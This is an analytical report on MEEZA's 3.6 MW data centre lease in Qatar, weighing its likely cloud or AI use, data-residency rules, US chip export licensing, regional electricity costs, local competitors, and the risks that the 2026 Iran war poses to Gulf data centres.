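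A chatbot usually makes fewer trips across the network and can take several seconds to write an answer, so an extra tenth of a second of delay hardly matters. A cloud company can therefore serve many Qatari chatbot users from Europe or elsewhere in the Gulf. It has a stronger reason to run the model in Qatar when users' questions contain data that has to stay in the country.

Training has even less need to be near users, because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply. Developers prefer very large sites where thousands of chips can exchange data quickly. A cloud company could use 3.6 MW to train a smaller model, or to adapt an existing one to Arabic or to a customer's documents. But it would have little reason to split a leading model's training between Doha and a larger site, because the slow connection between them would delay the chips at both.

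Ooredoo, a telecoms group majority-owned by the Qatari government, is leading a much larger venture in Indonesia, called Zankore, that is dedicated to AI computing. According to Fortune (2026), Zankore already has customers for around 200 MW, more than 50 times the size of the December lease, and aims to contract 1,000 MW within three years.

The most likely use of the 3.6 MW is therefore cloud hosting with some inference. If the customer gave a quarter of the power to AI, for example, that 900 kW would run three of NVIDIA's newest racks at full power, and the other 2.7 MW would support about 340 ordinary racks at the industry's typical 7.8 kW each.

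The customer could still use nearly all the power for AI. That would make more sense if it already had enough ordinary servers in Qatar, or if it had promised GPUs to a large local client.

### Data residency and MEEZA's other cloud deals

Under Qatar's data classification rules, organisations sort their data by sensitivity. Nasser told investors in 2023 that some data can go to a public cloud anywhere, while other data can go to a cloud only if it stays in the country. Large organisations were still working out which rules applied to their data, and he said this had slowed their move to the cloud.

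Each cloud company that wants to handle restricted data therefore needs capacity in Qatar, even if it has plenty of unused servers in Europe. This demand is dependable but limited by the size of the country's government and economy.

Data kept in Qatar isn't necessarily fully under Qatari control. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order American cloud companies to hand over data they control, including data stored abroad. This is one reason some organisations want a "sovereign" cloud, in which a local company also runs the systems. MEEZA sells such services, and three of its 2026 deals have much clearer purposes than the December lease.

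#### Qai's AI chips

The October 2026 agreement with Qai is clearly for AI. Qai will sell computing power from its GPUs to businesses, which can then use AI with data stored and governed under Qatari jurisdiction, according to Gulf Times.

The project is probably modest. In July Al-Ghaithani told investors that the work under discussion was not Qai's major project, because Qai planned to build its own AI data centre.

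#### Microsoft's sovereign private cloud

MEEZA also launched Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud in Qatar in 2026. Microsoft supplies the Azure Local software, and MEEZA provides the hardware, the building and the staff who run the service. Government bodies can connect through Qatar's Government Network without using the public internet. Customers can also back up some of their systems to Microsoft's public cloud.

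Microsoft supplies technology to MEEZA in this arrangement, whereas the hyperscaler in the December lease is MEEZA's tenant. The two companies work closely together, but that doesn't make it any more certain that Microsoft is the December customer.

#### The sovereign cloud region

The dedicated cloud region that MEEZA agreed to host in November 2026, for more than QAR 100 million, will run an enterprise resource planning platform, according to The Peninsula. Large organisations use such software for tasks such as accounting, purchasing and payroll. All the data will stay in Qatar.

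This is a large cloud contract with no stated AI purpose. Its value can't be compared directly with the price per megawatt of a hyperscale lease, because MEEZA will run the cloud as well as house it.

MEEZA is trying to sell more AI services of its own. Its 2025 annual report lists GPU rental and a "Sovereign AI Platform" among its products. In 2023, Nasser said the company still used mostly conventional hardware and wanted to add GPUs only as clients became ready to use them. The Qai deal suggests some clients are now ready, but it gives little indication of what the December customer will install.

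### US export rules for AI chips

If the December customer wants to install the most powerful AI chips in Qatar, it will probably need permission from the US government. Since October 2023 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export advanced AI chips to Qatar and several other Gulf states. The rule covers chips above certain performance limits, including NVIDIA's leading data centre GPUs, but not the processors in most ordinary servers.

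In May 2025 the department abandoned a broader plan that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the 2023 licence requirement for Qatar still applied in early 2026. The department has revised its chip rules repeatedly, and this lease will be affected by whichever rules are in force when the customer ships its hardware, possibly in 2028.

An American cloud company would need a licence even to send its own chips to its own racks in Doha, because the requirement depends on the destination. It would probably get approval more easily than a foreign company, since it would keep control of the chips and has to obey US law wherever it operates.

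A non-American company would need a licence too, even if it bought the chips outside the United States, because the rules also cover foreign-made chips that rely on US technology. Foreign-owned companies can get approval. In November 2025 the department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Qai is a Qatari company, so it would need a licence for any GPUs it installs at MEEZA that exceed the performance limits.

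A company with a Chinese parent would face the tightest restrictions. It would need a licence from the department for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, and the department has generally refused licences for the most powerful chips.

A refusal would not necessarily reduce MEEZA's income. The customer could fill the space with ordinary servers or less powerful AI chips, and it might have to pay for the full 3.6 MW in any case. But if the lease lets the customer cancel when it can't get a licence, MEEZA would carry part of the risk.

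## Qatar as a location: electricity, competitors and war risk

Qatar has cheap electricity and dependable local demand for cloud services, but its data centre market is small, and Iran has attacked the country repeatedly since the end of February 2026. For now, it looks like hyperscalers need data centres in Qatar to serve customers there. There is less evidence that the country is becoming a regional hub from which they would also serve neighbouring countries.

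MEA Tech Watch's *Meeza to quadruple Qatar data centre capacity to 50MW+ by 2030* argues that MEEZA's expansion could make Qatar a serious contender alongside the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia for hyperscale and AI computing. For that to happen, cloud companies would need a reason to install more computers in Qatar than Qatari customers require, and the most obvious reason is cheap power.

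### The electricity bill

Businesses in Qatar paid QAR 0.13 ($0.036) per kilowatt-hour for electricity in March 2025, including delivery and taxes, according to *Qatar electricity prices*, part of a comparison of about 150 countries. That price was 23% of the world average.

At that price, the 44 GWh that the December lease could use each year would cost:

44 million kWh × QAR 0.13 = QAR 5.7 million, or about $1.6 million

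This is the bill at full load, and the customer will probably use less. The price may also have changed since March 2025. Large businesses paid the same rate as small ones, so there is no sign of a bulk discount. Kahramaa, the state electricity and water company, has a separate application process for customers that need more than 5 MW, which would include M-VAULT 6 and M-VAULT 7.

The length of the lease depends on whether the QAR 444 million includes electricity. If the rent is the same as in MEEZA's 2024 lease, the lease would last nearly 15 years if the total is all rent. If the total includes electricity, the customer would pay about QAR 35.6 million a year for rent and electricity together, and the lease would last about 12.5 years.

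Nearly all of Qatar's electricity comes from natural gas. Fossil fuels supplied 99.98% of it in 2022 and solar power the rest, although Qatar's first large solar plant opened only in October of that year. Qatar aims to get 4 GW from large solar plants and another 200 MW from smaller systems, according to The Peninsula. At a typical 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour for gas power, generating 44 GWh a year would emit about 20,000 tonnes. These emissions are a drawback for a cloud company that has promised its customers clean energy.

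The low price also depends on government policy, which could change during a lease that may run into the 2040s. Kahramaa pays solar panel owners QAR 0.237 per kilowatt-hour for surplus power, 82% more than businesses pay for electricity. If businesses paid that rate, the data centre customer's yearly bill would be QAR 10.4 million. The rate may include an incentive to install panels, so it isn't a reliable guide to the cost of gas power.

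Gulf governments sometimes raise electricity prices. Bahrain increased its unsubsidised rate by 10% in January 2026, from 29 to 32 fils per kilowatt-hour, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Government Announces Electricity and Water Tariff Updates for 2026*.

### Electricity prices in other countries

Saudi Arabia has a special cloud computing rate of SAR 0.18 per kilowatt-hour, according to Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption*. In Dubai, DEWA's *Slab Tariff* lists a top rate of AED 0.38 for commercial and industrial customers, plus a fuel surcharge of AED 0.06 in June 2026. ADDC, an electricity distributor in Abu Dhabi, charges large industrial customers AED 0.27 off-peak and AED 0.366 at peak times, though a data centre may not qualify for the industrial rate.

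The European figure in the table is based on an assumed price of €0.15 per kilowatt-hour for a large business in Germany and an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| Location | Price per kWh | In QAR | Yearly bill for 44 GWh (QAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | QAR 0.13 | 0.13 | 5.7 million |
| Saudi Arabia | SAR 0.18 | 0.17 | 7.7 million |
| Abu Dhabi, industrial | AED 0.27–0.366 | 0.27–0.36 | 11.8–16.0 million |
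| Bahrain | BHD 0.032 | 0.31 | 13.6 million |
| Dubai, before VAT | AED 0.44 | 0.44 | 19.2 million |
| Germany, assumed price | €0.15 | 0.63 | 27.6 million |

Qatar is the cheapest location, but only by about QAR 2 million a year compared with Saudi Arabia. That is 7% of the average yearly rent if the December lease lasts 15 years, so a Saudi operator could match Qatar's total cost with a modest discount. Dubai is QAR 13.5 million a year more expensive than Qatar, a difference equal to 46% of the rent.

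The German bill would be slightly lower than the table shows, because a data centre there can use cool outside air for much of the year. At a PUE of 1.3, the same computers would need 41 GWh and cost about QAR 26 million, still four and a half times the Qatari bill.

Such a large difference could attract companies that train AI models or run them for users abroad, since they use a lot of power and have some choice of location. MEEZA has not reported much demand of this kind, and exporting the most powerful chips to Qatar requires a US licence.

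### Who keeps the saving

MEEZA argues that cheap power lets it earn higher margins than similar data centres elsewhere. According to MEA Tech Watch, the company put electricity at about 40% of a data centre's operating costs worldwide. If that share applies at the world average price, paying 23% of that price would cut total operating costs by about 31%, assuming electricity use and all other costs are the same.

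But MEEZA passes the cost of electricity on to its hyperscale customers, so it benefits from Qatar's cheaper electricity only if it can charge higher rent. For a cloud company choosing between Doha and Dubai, the cheaper electricity is worth about $86 per kilowatt per month at full load. MEEZA could in theory raise its rent by that amount before the customer would be better off in Dubai. The equivalent figure for Saudi Arabia is only about $13.

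A customer that must keep its data in Qatar can't use a data centre in Dubai or Saudi Arabia. Its alternatives to MEEZA are to build its own data centre there or rent from another Qatari operator, and either would presumably get the same cheap power. MEEZA therefore can't charge extra for cheap power unless its competitors have no space to rent. The prices it charges hyperscalers depend more on how scarce data centre space is in Qatar than on the cost of power.

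Cheap electricity can raise MEEZA's gross margin without increasing its profit. Suppose it earns a gross profit of QAR 11 million a year on rent of QAR 29.6 million and passes on the electricity at cost, so the size of the bill doesn't affect its profit. With Qatar's QAR 5.7 million bill, total revenue would be QAR 35.3 million and the gross margin 31%. With Dubai's QAR 19.2 million bill, revenue would be QAR 48.8 million and the margin 23%.

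The argument is stronger for smaller customers. If a company pays a fixed price for a rack with electricity included, MEEZA keeps whatever it saves on power, at least until a competitor offers a lower price.

### Competitors in Qatar

MEEZA's closest competitor is Syntys, the data centre company of the Qatari telecoms group Ooredoo. Ooredoo's chief executive, Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, said that Syntys started with 16 MW and had since doubled its capacity (Hancock, 2026, *Qatar’s Ooredoo, Nvidia, and Nokia unveil multi-billion-dollar AI compute platform*). That implies about 32 MW, nearly twice MEEZA's 18 MW, but Syntys's capacity is spread across several countries. Syntys had also signed for a 4.5 MW expansion.

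Syntys aims to have more than 120 MW across the Middle East by 2030, and Fakhroo expected it to be well ahead of that target. Analysys Mason's *Accelerated investment in AI data centres in the GCC region* (2025) discusses the 120 MW in its account of Qatar, so readers could think Syntys plans to build all of it there.

Syntys's most direct challenge to MEEZA is a 20 MW data centre in Qatar. Construction had started by 13 November 2026, according to MEED's *Syntys breaks ground on 20MW Qatar data centre* (2026), and the building is for the same uses as MEEZA's new sites, including hyperscale cloud and AI. After the December lease, MEEZA probably has about 22 MW left to sell in M-VAULT 6 and M-VAULT 7. Unless Syntys already has a tenant, its building would nearly double the capacity available to a hyperscaler looking for a few megawatts.

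If Syntys takes about two years to build the site, it will open around the end of 2028, when MEEZA may still be filling M-VAULT 7. Hyperscalers could then use each company's offer to get better terms from the other. Syntys raised QAR 2 billion for its regional expansion, and the American data centre company Iron Mountain is an investor. Ooredoo could offer network connections as part of a deal.

Ooredoo's larger AI plans are mostly outside Qatar. In June 2024 it agreed with NVIDIA to install thousands of GPUs in 26 data centres across Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and other countries. Hancock's article doesn't break the number down by country. Ooredoo will own 49% of Zankore, its Indonesian venture, and invest $800 million in it over five years. NVIDIA contributes computing expertise to the venture, and Nokia, a network equipment maker, contributes networking.

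Zankore's first 200 MW will be ten times the size of the new Syntys site in Qatar. Fakhroo said Indonesia had a large young population, plenty of land and good access to power. Of these, Qatar can match only the access to power. Ooredoo is majority-owned by the Qatari government, so its decision to put its biggest AI project in Indonesia counts against Qatar as a hub, although the project is also meant to serve South-East Asia.

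#### Qai and Brookfield

Qai, whose first GPUs MEEZA hosts, could eventually build something much larger than either MEEZA or Syntys. In December 2025 Qai announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investment company Brookfield for AI infrastructure in Qatar and other countries. In July 2026 Al-Ghaithani said that Qai hoped to attract foreign business to its planned AI data centre with Brookfield's help, but that he didn't know how large the site would be, according to a transcript MEEZA published.

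He said Qai had completely different customers from MEEZA. That is plausible while MEEZA sells mainly ordinary cloud capacity, but a hyperscaler that wanted more AI hardware in Qatar could rent from either. Qai is also the best test of the hub claim, because a large AI data centre would probably need customers outside Qatar to fill it. The venture's total budget also covers other countries and could include expensive chips, so it doesn't show how much the venture will build in Qatar.

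### Qatar compared with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Most of the very large figures for data centre capacity in the Gulf are for planned sites. Totals for operating capacity are hard to compare because some count only the power for computers and others count power for the whole site. Estimates for the UAE and Saudi Arabia are usually in the hundreds of megawatts each. MEEZA and Syntys together have about 50 MW, some of it outside Qatar. Other companies have data centres in Qatar too, but the country's total is probably much smaller than the UAE's or Saudi Arabia's.

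| Company or project | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| MEEZA, Qatar | 18 MW | Another 44 MW |
| Syntys, Qatar | Not published separately | Another 20 MW |
| Syntys, all Middle East | About 32 MW | Over 120 MW in total by 2030 |
| Stargate UAE | First part due in 2026 or 2027 | 1,000 MW in total |

Stargate UAE is a group of AI data centres backed by companies including G42, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Analysys Mason expected its first 200 MW in 2026 or 2027. That would be about three times the 64 MW that MEEZA and Syntys are adding in Qatar.

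The UAE's larger population explains only part of the difference. Once MEEZA and Syntys finish their planned buildings, they will have at least 82 MW of known capacity in Qatar, or about 27 watts per resident. Stargate UAE alone would provide about 90 watts for each of the UAE's roughly 11 million residents. It can be that large because its owners expect to sell AI computing abroad.

The state-backed AI company Humain and the data centre operator AirTrunk plan to invest $3 billion in Saudi data centres. At MEEZA's costs of $10 million to $13.5 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 220 to 300 MW, if none of the money goes on chips. This rough conversion suggests that one Saudi partnership could build several times as much capacity as MEEZA.

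Analysys Mason published its forecast in December 2025, before the war, so some of these projects and some of Qatar's may be late or smaller than planned.

Network routes don't give Qatar an obvious advantage either. Hancock reports an estimate that nearly 90% of data between Asia and Europe passes through the Middle East, but most of the cables carrying it run through the Red Sea and Egypt. Qatar is inside the Gulf, and its undersea cables must pass through the Strait of Hormuz to reach the open ocean. It also has land connections through its neighbours.

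### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at countries across the Gulf. On 1 March, drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. They hit the two in the UAE directly, and a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

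AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and networks. Customers can keep copies of their systems in more than one zone in case one fails. The drones put two of the three UAE zones out of action at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. According to the article, Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

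AWS reported structural damage and power failures after the explosions, and in some places the water used to fight fires caused further damage. A Tier III certificate, spare generators and a second power path would not protect a data centre from this, because the backup equipment is on the same site as the computers.

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit AWS sites again later in the war. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

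Most of the affected customers had restarted their systems in other AWS regions, using backups or data they could still copy. Rules that require some organisations to keep their data in Qatar create demand for MEEZA's buildings, but they also prevent those organisations from using the safest kind of backup, a copy far from the Gulf. They can keep a second copy elsewhere in Qatar, but the country is only about 160 km long, so one series of attacks could reach both sites.

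The problem could increase demand in Qatar if organisations start paying for two local sites. It could also lead the government to allow encrypted backups abroad, which would make local capacity less important.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to Haranas. A MEEZA building could therefore be a more likely target if it housed an American cloud company. The December customer may have wanted to keep its name and location secret partly for this reason, although such secrecy was common before the war.

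### The war in Qatar

Iran has attacked Qatar, although there appear to be no public reports of damage to a data centre there. On 2 March an Iranian drone attack stopped production at Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies natural gas for export. Two days later a missile hit Al Udeid, the largest US air base in the region. Damage at Ras Laffan has cut Qatar's gas export capacity by nearly 17%, and repairs could take three to five years.

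Iran attacked Ras Laffan and Al Udeid even though Qatar had better relations with it than most of its neighbours did. The attacks contradict what MEA Tech Watch suggested, which was that Qatar's neutrality had largely kept it from being a direct target and that this could become an advantage for its data centres.

A ceasefire began on 8 April, but fighting resumed on 8 July. The US carried out new strikes as late as the beginning of November, when Euronews' *Qatar sees 'hope' for US-Iran deal as proposals exchanged in real time* (2026) reported that mediators were still passing proposals between the two sides.

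The conflict was unresolved when MEEZA announced the December lease. Ravid (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 4 December that the United States and Iran were holding no significant negotiations and that the US naval blockade of Iran continued. President Trump had said he would not decide what to do next before the new year.

Qatar is one of the main mediators between the United States and Iran. It has proposed an interim deal in which the United States would end the blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into its bombed nuclear sites, according to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026). Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an agreement with Oman, but the United States objects to that agreement. On 6 December, Carrión (2026), in *Catar, un mediador bajo el fuego cruzado*, described Qatar as staying in contact with both sides despite Iranian attacks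 on its gas industry.

The strait matters to MEEZA because ships have to pass through it to reach Qatar's ports. In July Al-Ghaithani said none of MEEZA's projects had supply problems. But M-VAULT 6 and M-VAULT 7 were at an early stage, so most of their generators, transformers and chillers had probably not arrived. MEEZA could bring equipment overland through Saudi Arabia or by air, though this would cost more for the heaviest items.

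### MEEZA's lack of war insurance

On the July investor call, Al-Ghaithani said he didn't think any insurer would cover acts of war. Corby later said that MEEZA had asked its broker about war cover, but the price was extremely high and payout limits were low, so buying it made no financial sense "at this stage" (MEEZA).

MEEZA's ordinary insurance had become slightly cheaper per megawatt. The policy runs from January to December, and Corby expected the price to rise for 2027, but not enough to significantly affect the data centre margin. Ordinary policies usually exclude war, so the lower price per megawatt is not evidence that insurers consider Qatar safe from attack.

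Without war insurance, an attack could cost MEEZA more than it can easily afford. At $10 million per megawatt, the 24 MW M-VAULT 6 will cost about QAR 874 million. MEEZA's equity (its assets minus its debts) was QAR 761 million in June. If a missile destroyed the building, MEEZA would presumably still owe the bank for most of the construction cost. The Qatari government might help, since it regards some data centres as critical, but it has not publicly promised to.

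Even a small yearly risk of attack would noticeably reduce the return on the December lease. In the earlier example, MEEZA spends QAR 131 million and earns 11% a year over 15 years. A 1% chance each year of an attack that permanently ended the income would lower the expected return to about 9.9%, just below MEEZA's target range of 10 to 12%. A 5% chance would lower it to about 5.4%. The 1% and 5% figures are illustrations, because nobody can measure the actual risk with much confidence.

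At a 1% risk, a fair yearly premium to insure the QAR 131 million would be about QAR 1.3 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. MEEZA could probably afford that. Corby called the price extremely high, which suggests that insurers saw a greater risk, or wanted a large margin because one war could damage many insured buildings at once.

Stronger buildings might reduce the damage. In September the UAE was considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. When an investor asked whether MEEZA could make its designs less vulnerable, Al-Ghaithani said they could withstand events such as earthquakes and floods, but that anything else was beyond the company's control. M-VAULT 7's design was nearly finished by then, so a major change would have delayed it.

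### How the war has affected MEEZA's business

Corby estimated that the conflict had reduced MEEZA's revenue by QAR 10 to 20 million in the first half of 2026. Revenue was QAR 217.3 million, up 15% on a year earlier. On his estimate, it would have grown by about 21 to 26% without the conflict, though some of that growth came from buying Blackarrow.

The losses were mainly in one-off technology projects. For about six weeks, customers put off decisions, and Blackarrow couldn't reach some places where it had work, including military sites and the airport. Data centre tenants kept paying for their space under long contracts, so this part of MEEZA's business was less exposed to a short interruption.

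Customers also took longer to pay, which matters more than usual while MEEZA is spending heavily on construction. By late July the company had received a substantial amount of the overdue money, and Corby expected unpaid bills, excluding Blackarrow, to fall to about QAR 120 million by the end of the year.

A longer war could affect MEEZA through the government's finances. Gas exports provide much of the state's income, and government bodies are important customers for local cloud services. If lower exports forced these bodies to delay digital projects, hyperscalers would have less reason to expand in Qatar. The effect would probably not show in MEEZA's revenue for several years, because hyperscalers would still be paying rent on their existing leases.

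### The leases signed since July

Corby told investors in July that the war had not changed customers' willingness to sign for new capacity. MEEZA leased 8 MW in September and 3.6 MW in December, both after the ceasefire had collapsed. These leases are worth about as much per megawatt as the one signed in October 2025, before the war, so there is no sign that customers demanded a discount for the risk.

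The leases support Corby's claim, but they may be evidence mainly about customers that had nearly decided before July. Both may have grown out of the two deals that he described as nearly complete at the time. A cloud company that had spent months checking a site and negotiating terms would lose time by starting again elsewhere, and if its customers needed their data in Qatar, it would have few other sites to choose from.

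On the same call, however, Al-Ghaithani said that the conflict had slowed early discussions about several possible projects, including one with a client that wanted "quite a big site". Any customers that decided against Qatar would not appear in MEEZA's announcements, so its signed leases can't show how many it lost.

Other companies have also continued to invest. Syntys started building its 20 MW site in November, and in August Fakhroo said Ooredoo was going ahead at full speed despite the conflict. AWS intends to replace its damaged infrastructure in Bahrain and the UAE. But these companies already had customers and investments in the region, so they had more reason to stay than a newcomer would have to enter.

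MEEZA has not disclosed the December lease's termination and force majeure terms, which also affect how much confidence the lease shows. A force majeure clause excuses a party from obligations that an event outside its control, such as a war, prevents it from meeting. It could determine whether the customer keeps paying after an attack, whether MEEZA has to rebuild, and how long the customer must wait before it can leave.

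Such clauses often cover only events that the parties could not have foreseen. The war had already lasted nine months when MEEZA announced the lease, so a general clause might not protect either side. Their lawyers probably dealt with the risk explicitly, perhaps by listing the kinds of attack or shipping delay that the clause would cover.

The lease is much stronger evidence that a hyperscaler considers Qatar safe enough if the customer has to pay for most of the term even when the conflict gets worse. If the customer can cancel cheaply because of the war before the capacity is ready, it has reserved space at little risk and can decide later whether to use it.
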